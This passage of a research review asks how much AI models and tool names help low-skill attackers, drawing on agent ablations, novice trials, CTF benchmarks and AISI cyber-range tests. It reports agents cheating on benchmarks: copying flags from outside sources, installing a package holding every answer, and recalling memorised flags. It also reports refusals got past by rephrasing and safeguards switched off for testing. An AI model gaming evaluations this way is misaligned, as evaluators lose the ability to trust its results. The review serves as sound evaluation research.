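| Change to the plain agent | Challenges solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
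| No extra packages | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Less reliable format for commands | 73 |
| Smaller model (GPT-4o mini) choosing actions | 71 |

A difference of three challenges could be chance. The test also had little room to show a benefit from the tools, because the agent scored close to the maximum and had five attempts in which to work around a missing program.

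Some of the agent's success may have come from memorized answers. It occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other challenges. When the researchers told it to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, though seven of those seemed easy enough to answer almost immediately. The researchers suspect the models' training data included part of the benchmark.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

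GPT-4 gained far less from the ATT&CK tree than the two weaker models did, and Sonnet 4.5 did not need Incalmo on at least one network where Sonnet 3.5 did. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey that also includes its own tests, describes a similar trend in agent design. Developers often divided the work among several agents so that no single model had to track too much information. Stronger models need this less, and the survey found that single-agent designs beat most multi-agent ones on capture-the-flag challenges.

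*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) compared a single agent with a design that had separate parts for reconnaissance, planning and evaluation, and concluded that structure can make agents more stable and more successful.

How much a toolkit helps also depends on the difficulty of the task. By late 2024, a plain agent could solve nearly all of InterCode, while models still needed Incalmo to attack most multi-computer networks. As models improve, a toolkit will probably help less on the same test, though it may help more again if evaluators move to harder targets. The clearest evidence would come from running old and new models on the same networks, with and without the toolkit, under the same time limit. Anthropic's Equifax comparison is close to this design, but it covers a single network and has no result for Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo.

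### Whether a low-skill user could obtain and run the software

The code for PentestGPT, the ATT&CK agent and Incalmo is public, but Ji and colleagues release CTFAgent only to researchers at recognised institutions, after a review. Successful Incalmo attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Access to a suitable model was a bigger obstacle in 2025. Singer and colleagues got meaningful results only from commercial models, and OpenAI's safeguards stopped them from testing its newest ones. That obstacle may be shrinking, since *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) ran the old PentestGPT software with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, on ordinary university computers.

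Once it is running, Incalmo removes far more of the work for a user without security knowledge than PentestGPT or the ATT&CK agent does. Incalmo's user supplies a goal and some details of the network, and the model does the rest. The other two programs need a person to run commands throughout and to notice when something has gone wrong.

Running Incalmo against a real target would be harder. It relies on known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says that threatening real networks would require new tools. Writing those tools takes the expertise that the toolkit otherwise replaces, so a low-skill user would depend on someone else to add them. The user would also have to install the software and deal with defenders, who were absent from the tests.

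No novice operated the software in any of these experiments. For the 37 successes on 40 networks, the researchers built the toolkit, set up the networks and ran the toolkit themselves.

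## Trials with human novices

In most trials, people with little security skill got somewhat further with AI than without it, but the gains were often too small to distinguish from chance. None of the trials described here gave tool names to some participants and withheld them from others. The trials are still useful for judging the effect of names because they show where novices get stuck and whether a name could have helped.

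### RAND's trial of chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds. They randomly gave half the participants access to AI and compared them with the rest, who had none.

The challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and included three complete attack chains. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so they had to decide what to ask, judge the answer and carry it out themselves.

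Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The gains mentioned earlier, 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, were on the easiest chain. The estimated effects on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain might be too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had roughly 39 of them. If 30% of those novices completed the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +39 points, which includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain, RAND would have needed about 111 novices in each group.

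The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. Under the same assumptions, the 13-point difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may have a "skill-levelling" effect, which other studies have found, but they call their own evidence for it limited.

The results are also limited to chatbots from 2025. In RAND's follow-up, newer AI agents solved each of the same challenges in under an hour. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's latest test, in December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated network by themselves, but that AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

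### Onboarding and execution

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which improves performance on every task in the chain.

Both kinds of uplift can produce the same completion rate, as these invented figures show.

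| | First question | Rest of the chain | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Onboarding uplift only | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Execution uplift | 63% | 76% | 48% |

Researchers can tell them apart only by scoring each question separately, as RAND did. The distinction matters most on hard chains, where help with the first stage adds little because people nearly always fail a later one. This could help explain why AI made little difference on RAND's harder chains.

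The example assumes that the extra people who get past the first question do as well on later questions as the others who get past it. They may do worse, since they needed help to get started. Execution uplift is harder to detect if few participants reach the later questions, so the RAND results don't rule it out.

A tool's name seems most likely to matter during onboarding. A novice who doesn't know which program to start with may give up at once. A chatbot can name one, explain basic terms, or encourage the person to keep trying, and RAND's estimate combines these effects. A comparison group with a search engine and a short list of tools might have shown some of the same onboarding uplift without any AI.

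### Speed and refusals

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, a given novice's true speedup could exceed 2.2 times.

Half the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. That is about one in five of the participants with AI access, or roughly 16 people. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient.

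The trial measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, which is the right measure of what an ordinary user would have gained from those products. It could understate the models' capabilities, which is why OpenAI uses versions that almost never refuse when it tests whether a model has reached a risk threshold.

### Code written by models

"Script kiddies" are low-skill attackers who traditionally depend on other people's programs. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied whether code from mid-2025 models would help them. The study uses eight tasks that a novice might realistically attempt, covering five of ATT&CK's tactics. Each task is divided into steps, and experts checked that the steps were feasible.

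In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with model-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). The code group completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were a coin toss, this group would come out ahead on seven or more tasks about one time in 28.

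A second analysis, by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (95% interval 46% to 72%) that a person with the code would do better than a person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues think the result was not significant because the analysis had only eight data points, one for each task. The small number of tasks is also a reason for caution about applying the 0.88 figure to other tasks.

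Weaker participants gained more. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of this gain could be regression to the mean. People who do badly on one task through bad luck tend to do better on the next, whatever help they get, so ranking participants by their results without the code would exaggerate the weaker ones' gain.

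Che and colleagues also found that the models seldom refused the requests in their tests.

The comparison gave novices much more help than a tool's name. A person who receives working code may not need to know which standard program does the same job. The result suggests that novices can use a working tool, but not that they could have found or written one after hearing its name.

### Meta's trial in 2024

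An earlier trial by Meta, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), had a weaker design. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one hacking challenge with only search engines and the open web, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's model Llama 3 405B.

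With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert completed every phase of a challenge in either hour.

Because the hour without AI always came first, participants could apply what they had learned to the second challenge, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Wan and colleagues could have dealt with this by having half the participants use the model first. Other problems could have made the model look less useful than it was. Some participants may have been short of time in the second hour because of scheduled meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers.

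One exchange in the paper shows how a user can learn names from a model. A participant asked about weaknesses in a type of printer and what a particular network port number was for. Llama's answer named the protocol that uses the port, which gave the participant a term to search for, and described some of the protocol's common weaknesses.

One experienced participant thought the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. A list of general tools would have helped this person little, because the exploits the model failed to identify were specific to the target.

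### Teams that chose to use AI

*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published by the training company Hack The Box, provides a much larger, non-experimental comparison. It covers a three-day online competition in November 2025 with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams were human-only. These counts include only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

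In what the company calls a "controlled comparison", the teams decided for themselves whether to use AI. A team that can connect an agent to the competition's systems may already be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. If so, some of the difference in results would exist without the AI.

Eighty-seven of the AI teams (72.5%) and 441 of the human-only teams (46%) solved at least one challenge. On the easiest challenges, the average solve rates were 42.6% with AI and 19.1% without.

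The headline figure is a solve rate 3.2 times as high with AI, but the report also gives solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, which is only 1.7 times as high. The lower figure appears to cover only teams that solved at least one challenge. The figures also differ because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solve. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and another 5%, while human teams solve them 40% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 1.5 and 5, which average 3.25, but the AI teams' average solve rate is only 1.6 times the human teams' average.

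The AI advantage shrank among teams near the top of the rankings:

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, as a multiple of the human-only rate |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

Hack The Box interprets these groups as stages of a career, from beginners to elite professionals. But the rankings measure how well teams did in the competition, including any help from AI, not how skilled they were beforehand. The "all" row also includes the best teams, so no row covers only low-skill users.

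The headline of IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) gives the opposite impression. The speed results offer some support for the claim about elite teams, since the top 5% of AI teams were about four times as fast as their human-only counterparts, while AI teams overall were only 1.4 times as fast. But the top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams, and the solve rates don't show that AI made beginners worse.

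### One novice with a security agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* describes in detail how one novice used a ready-made agent. She was one of the paper's two authors, a computer science student with about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. Over almost a year, she practised on one set of challenges and then attempted five from Austria's national competition.

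The agent framework, CAI, came with standard programs such as Nmap and Burp Suite. The researchers compared the student's results with survey answers from people who had tried the same challenges the previous year. For each challenge, between 4 and 18 respondents reported whether they had solved it.

| Challenge | Student solved it? | Student's hours | Respondents' average hours | Student's attempts | Respondents' average attempts |
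|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation, beginner | Yes | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
| Web, easy | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Miscellaneous, easy | Yes | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Cryptography, medium | No | 10 | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Reverse engineering, hard | Yes | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

The student made more attempts than average at every challenge. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* attributes this to quick exploration of different strategies, which could be good for learning. The extra attempts may also mean that many of the agent's suggestions were wrong.

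The help she described resembles RAND's onboarding uplift. Before the study, she hadn't known "how and where to start". The agent gave her an overview of possible approaches, put the tasks in order and suggested suitable tools. She valued this structure most in the early stages and later felt able to do beginner-level tasks by herself.

In the beginner-level challenge, having the right program and knowing its name were not enough. CAI could not operate GDB, a standard program for examining software as it runs, so the student had to work out one of the values by hand, which added time and attempts. A user with no technical background might have been stuck at that point.

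### Two biology trials and their methods

Two biology trials compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. One found no significant benefit and the other found a large one, and differences in their methods help explain why.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete practical tasks. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned participants to internet access with or without models. The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

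The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. RAND's harder attack chains had the same problem.

Counting partial progress was more informative. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

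In the other trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based questions and problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.5 times. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

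Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. One exception was a set of short-answer questions across many subjects, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

Computer tasks need no manual skill, which probably explains some of the difference between the trials. In the laboratory, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching.

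The wording of the tasks may be another reason. Hong and colleagues gave participants only broad goals, without definitions or instructions, so they had to describe what they needed in their own words. Zhang and colleagues took several of their question sets from existing tests of biological knowledge. Hong and colleagues point out that experts wrote the questions in two of these tests and used technical terms. A novice who copied such a question into a chatbot would supply an expert's vocabulary without having to know it.

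### What novices fail to ask for

Security novices also have trouble getting good help from AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. Twelve had no cybersecurity expertise and another ten were novices. The researchers provided a chatbot and analysed 2,299 messages between it and the participants.

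Experienced participants wrote prompts with more technical detail and got better results. Novices' vaguer prompts led to errors and failed attempts. Less experienced participants also tended to repeat a request in the hope of a better answer, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". As the competition went on, many teams stopped asking for help with individual steps and handed the AI whole tasks.

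The researchers ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same challenges. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 possible points, enough for second place, and cost $96. Tang and colleagues conclude that the human players often limited performance more than the model's reasoning did. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the players, because the agents could run tools and react to the results themselves, while the chatbot needed a person to relay information in both directions.

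If a model can do something but a novice doesn't know how to ask for it, naming a tool could help by making the request more specific. A novice who asks how to examine a website could get a general explanation. If the novice names a program made for the job, the model is more likely to explain how to use that program and what its output means. The novice can also search for the program's name when the model's answer is unclear.

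On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 24 percentage points higher than assisted novices. This gap shows how much novices could gain from using AI better, but knowing the names of tools and frameworks might close only a small part of it. Novices could have lost some of those points by rejecting correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who already has a well-written question may need only to copy it into the chatbot and trust the answer.

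Skill with AI might also make up for not knowing the names. In the university competition, some people with little security expertise but a lot of AI experience scored competitively, while people with intermediate security expertise and little AI experience solved few challenges. The groups were small, and the researchers did not assign people's experience, so other differences between them could explain the result. Some participants with little or no security knowledge also learned the concepts they lacked from the chatbot, without knowing the terms beforehand, and then solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have attempted.

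In the laboratory trial, people who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models effectively may take more prompting skill than four hours of training can provide.

Poor questions are only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the laboratory trial's transcripts for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that newer models were more accurate.

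Hong and colleagues had seen a sign of this when participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. On one task, the group with models submitted its first requests sooner but was no more likely to request the right materials. The models seem to have given people names faster without making those names more accurate. Novices can't easily tell a wrong name from a right one, so a reliable list from an expert could have helped them more than the models' suggestions did. Such a list should help less as models become more accurate.

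### What the researchers assigned

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description of the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. It also warns that not every uplift study is a randomised trial. Only three of the eight studies here clearly assigned participants at random.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | How people came to be in each group |
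|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Chatbots or no AI | At random |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Model-written code or internet only | Not stated in the abstract |
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees | Llama 3 or search engines | Everyone did both, without AI first |
| Hack The Box | 1,078 teams | AI agents or human-only teams | Teams chose |
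| *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* | 1 student and 29 survey respondents | A security agent or the respondents' usual methods | No assignment |
| Tang and colleagues | 41 competitors | More and less experienced users of a chatbot | No assignment |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Models and internet or internet only | At random |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Models and internet or internet only | 47 at random, 10 by alternating between tasks |

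In every study that compared people with and without AI, any tool names the AI gave came with its explanations, code or other help. The results therefore include the value of names the AI supplied, but do not measure the extra value of a name supplied by someone else.

One task in the computer-based biology trial comes closest to testing that. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants, with or without access to models, the published paper that described the key method. People without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, which the researchers regard as similar. Models helped on the other seven sets of tasks. The researchers suggest that models usually help partly by finding the right source, and that providing the source removed this advantage.

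If the same is true in security, a list of suitable tools could give people with only a search engine some of the help they would otherwise get from AI, which would reduce the measured uplift from AI. But this evidence comes from one task, and every participant had the paper, so it is unknown how each group would have done without it. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions to participants, and the models refused some requests.

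Chat records could provide some evidence without a new trial. Tang and colleagues have the messages from their competition, and Hong and colleagues logged chats and searches. Researchers could check in such records whether the participant or the model named a tool first, and whether the participant then managed to use it. They would still need a randomised trial to measure the effect of supplying the name, because people who already know what to ask for usually know other useful things.

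## Agents run with non-expert instructions

By April 2026, AI agents could solve RAND's security challenges with almost no help from the person running them. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents on a user's computer, the challenges from RAND's human trial, in which people using 2025 chatbots had gained little. The agents solved them all, including the attack chains that almost no participant had completed. This suggests that a user's security vocabulary matters much less with an agent than with a chatbot. However, the researchers changed several things at once, and an agent can sometimes solve a challenge without carrying out the attack that the challenge was supposed to test.

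### RAND's challenges without the novices

RAND ran Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote simple prompts "lacking any meaningful cyber knowledge" and intervened only to work around hung processes. Each challenge took under an hour, compared with the eight hours participants had in the human trial, and model fees for the whole set were less than $20.

Unlike a chatbot, Claude Code installs and runs programs itself, and it can write a script if it has no suitable program. Script kiddies therefore no longer need someone more skilled to prepare their code. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

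### What a tool's name could still add

If an agent always reaches the goal without a list of tools, adding the list can't raise its success rate. On RAND's challenges, a list could at most have saved part of an hour and part of the $20. But an agent that can solve each challenge may still fail on some attempts. If it succeeds two times in three, a tool's name could still help, especially if the user is a novice who would give up after one failure.

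Records of agents' actions suggest that naming a tool could save more work during reconnaissance than during exploitation. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 CTF challenges. Reconnaissance took up 52% of the agents' steps and exploitation only 15%. During exploitation, the most common technique was writing a script for the challenge, so the name of a ready-made program would often have been unnecessary.

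Agents may also stick to their usual methods whatever the prompt contains. Milner and colleagues describe an earlier study, CyBiasBench, that recorded 630 sessions by five agents under four prompt conditions. Each agent concentrated on a few of the ten attack families regardless of the prompt. If agents are equally set in their choice of tools, adding a line of tool names to the prompt might change little. In the STRIATUM-CTF experiment, extra documentation made no detectable difference to an agent that already had its tools. That result is consistent with this possibility, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

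The challenge can provide guidance that the prompt leaves out. If RAND's agents received the same series of questions as the participants in the human trial, those questions gave them a rough workflow despite the simple prompts. An attacker choosing a real target would not have those questions.

### Separating the model, the software and the operator

RAND's follow-up used newer models, an agent instead of a chatbot, and researchers instead of novices. Two further tests would separate the effects of these changes.

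| Test | Models | Software | Operator | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's human trial, novice group | 2025 | Chatbot | Novice | |
| First missing test | 2026 | Chatbot | Novice | Newer models |
| Second missing test | 2026 | Agent | Novice | Agent instead of chatbot |
| RAND's follow-up | 2026 | Agent | Researcher | Researcher instead of novice |

The second missing test would most directly measure what low-skill users can now do. Repeating it with a list of tools in the prompt would show how much naming the tools helps them.

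Replacing RAND's researchers with novices may change the results, even with simple prompts. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution and what a completed attack looked like, and they could tell when a process had hung. A novice might stop a scan that was only slow, or leave a hung one running for hours. Novices would also have to install Claude Code, which Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge some non-technical people may find daunting, although a chatbot can guide them through it.

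The targets were also undefended, so an agent could try one unsuitable program after another without anyone responding. Against a security team, one conspicuous mistake might end the attack, so expert advice on which tool to use could help more than it did here. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. They add that AI may be helping defenders too, which tests of attack alone can't measure.

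### Checking how the agent got the flag

One of RAND's agents saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a real danger, because an agent could quickly exploit a system whose owners had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

Changes that one run leaves on the target can also distort experiments on naming. If researchers run an agent without tool names and then run another with the names on the same target, without resetting it, the second agent may succeed because of what the first left behind. The researchers would then wrongly credit the names. Resetting the target before every run would prevent this.

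Even on a fresh target, an agent can find a flag without exploiting anything. The designer may have left the flag exposed, or it may have been in the model's training data. Milner and colleagues therefore labelled every action in each run by stage and technique, identified the first that actually exploited the target, and noted where the flag first appeared. They counted the exploitation as verified only if it came before the target revealed the flag.

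A language model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI judged the runs separately. Security researchers then judged 92 cases without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that exploitation had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had obtained a flag without demonstrating an exploit.

The table gives the median results for the six models on each collection of challenges.

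| Collection | Runs that recovered a flag | Recovered flags with verified exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

The researchers verified exploitation for 62% to 87% of recovered flags, depending on the collection. Requiring verification lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the models' ranking.

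Agents earned some of the remaining flags without shortcuts. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the agent had worked out the flag in 115 of these cases and remembered it in only nine. The verified scores exclude flags that agents worked out in their reasoning, so they understate how many the agents earned.

Naming a tool could lead agents to take more shortcuts. For example, a program that lists the readable text in a file is useful for legitimate analysis, but it will also reveal a flag the designer forgot to hide. An agent given the program's name might recover more flags without becoming better at exploitation.

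Such cases are hard to filter out. Milner and colleagues searched for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag, but this picked out 28.2% of the verified recoveries and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. Telling the two apart required the whole sequence of actions and results.

### Remembered and copied solutions

Many CTF challenges have public solutions, which a model may have seen in training or may find online. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested how much this matters using 180 challenges from the NYU collection. They told the D-CIPHER agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on its own reasoning. The tools and cost limit stayed the same, and the agent had three attempts at each challenge.

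| Model | Solved with the ordinary prompt | Solved with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| Average | 13.6% | 9.7% |

The average success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 49 successes in 360 to 35 in 360. If the results were independent, the 95% interval would run from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 9, so the drop could be due to chance.

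Lee and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the agent no longer recalling known solutions. They meant to let it use general security knowledge, but a ban on "any pre-trained knowledge" could also discourage a model from using tools it knows about. The drop could instead understate the effect of recall, because a model may be unable to ignore a solution it remembers.

Web access had a larger effect. Adding a search tool to D-CIPHER raised its success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%, but the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them, the agent copied a flag from an outside source. In one case, it installed a software package that contained all the benchmark's answers.

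Searching isn't always cheating, since human players routinely look up techniques and an attacker can do the same. However, a real target has no published write-up ending in a flag, although it may have a known flaw that others have described.

Both problems can distort an experiment on naming tools. Public write-ups usually mention the tools used, so a tool's name in the prompt might help a model reproduce a memorized solution or give it a better search term for finding one. Neither benefit would apply to a target that nobody had written about.

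New challenges reduce the risk that agents are repeating memorized solutions. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions, where the agents solved 6.3% of challenges, compared with 14.4% on the NYU collection. Memorized solutions may account for some of the difference, but the live challenges may also have been harder. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may have been trained on more solutions or be able to solve more challenges without them.

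### Why the token budget has to stay fixed

An agent with more tokens can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured this using 291 security tasks, with help from ten professionals. Lyptus estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.3 Codex's estimated horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task to 10.5 hours with ten million.

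Multiplying the token budget by five multiplied the horizon by about 3.4. Lyptus found that horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress in models. If researchers gave the larger budget only to the agent with named tools, they could easily mistake the effect of the extra tokens for an effect of the names.

A fixed budget prevents that mistake, but its size still affects the result. Suppose an agent uses 600,000 tokens on unsuitable programs before finding the right one, then needs 1.6 million to finish. With a limit of two million, it fails unless somebody names the program, so researchers who tested only that limit would conclude that naming was essential. With a limit of ten million, it succeeds either way, and the name only reduces token use.

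*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting results across a range of inference budgets and comparing models at the same budget. They consider large budgets informative about well-resourced attackers and small ones about people with fewer resources. But low-skill users are not necessarily poor, and RAND's entire set of challenges cost less than $20.

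McFadyen and colleagues include two sets of cyber tests from AISI. The agents had up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 CTF challenges and up to 100 million for a simulated attack on a company network. In both sets, the software signalled when an agent had completed the task. In a real attack, an agent may have to work out for itself whether it has succeeded, and a novice might not be able to correct it if it is wrong.

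Even with a small token budget, a model may solve so many tasks that naming tools can't raise its score much. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites with only 2.5 million tokens per task. Researchers would need harder tasks to measure whether naming tools helps these models.

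### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI also tests whether agents can carry out a complete attack on a cyber range. Its earlier ranges contained planted vulnerabilities arranged in a sequence. In those ranges, the agent started with access to the network and faced no active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts.

Both ranges that Mythos Preview completed in the spring were of this kind. One was an attack on a company network, which GPT-5.5 also completed in three of ten attempts. The other was a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

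On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range had stronger security controls and no planted route in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

Help Net Security reports that the agents started on a computer running Kali Linux, with access to the network but no login details for it. Their goal was to take administrative control of the fictional company's research systems by recovering the scrambled form of a particular administrator's password. AISI gave them this objective but no instructions on how to achieve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the agents also had no internet access.

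| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which may be the time for its fastest run. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

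The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. The larger of Lyptus's two budgets, ten million tokens, would have stopped that run less than a seventh of the way through.

Both Astra models succeeded without the prompt naming a tool. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, so naming tools might still have made it more reliable. The agents had Kali's installed programs and also built or repaired tools of their own. AISI's test therefore shows what an agent can do when somebody has set up suitable software, which is more help than a list of tool names.

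The objective was also more precise than a novice would probably write. It specified the account to target and the information that would give control of it. Someone without security knowledge might ask only for access to the company's research. The Astra models might have worked out the rest, but AISI would have to run the range again with a vaguer goal to find out.

GPT-5.6 Sol would be the best of the three models for an experiment on naming, because it failed every time and so has the most room to improve. Naming standard programs in the prompt might not be enough for it to succeed, because the Astra models succeeded partly by devising new techniques, which a prompt could not have named in advance.

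A configuration error made the range easier than AISI intended, because the agents could reach protected internal services from the start without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this starting position "assumed compromise". An outsider with little skill would still need a way into the network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

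The range's defences were also incomplete: its computers had automated protection but there was no security team, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI still regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. A larger budget, better scaffolding or a person guiding the agent could improve on them.

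The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him cautioning that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves.

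He also expects openly available models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, since AISI estimates that they are four to six months behind the leading models. That would matter for low-skill users because AISI's results depend on the safeguards being off. An ordinary customer can't turn off the safeguards in OpenAI's products, but people can modify an open model and share a version that rarely refuses.

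## Records of real misuse

AI companies, security firms and police have records of people using AI in real attacks. These records show what attackers ask AI to do when no researcher has set the goal. One attacker, who seems to have had little skill, used ready-made coding agents to break into at least 14 companies. But nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without AI, or without particular tool names, so the records can't measure uplift.

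### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

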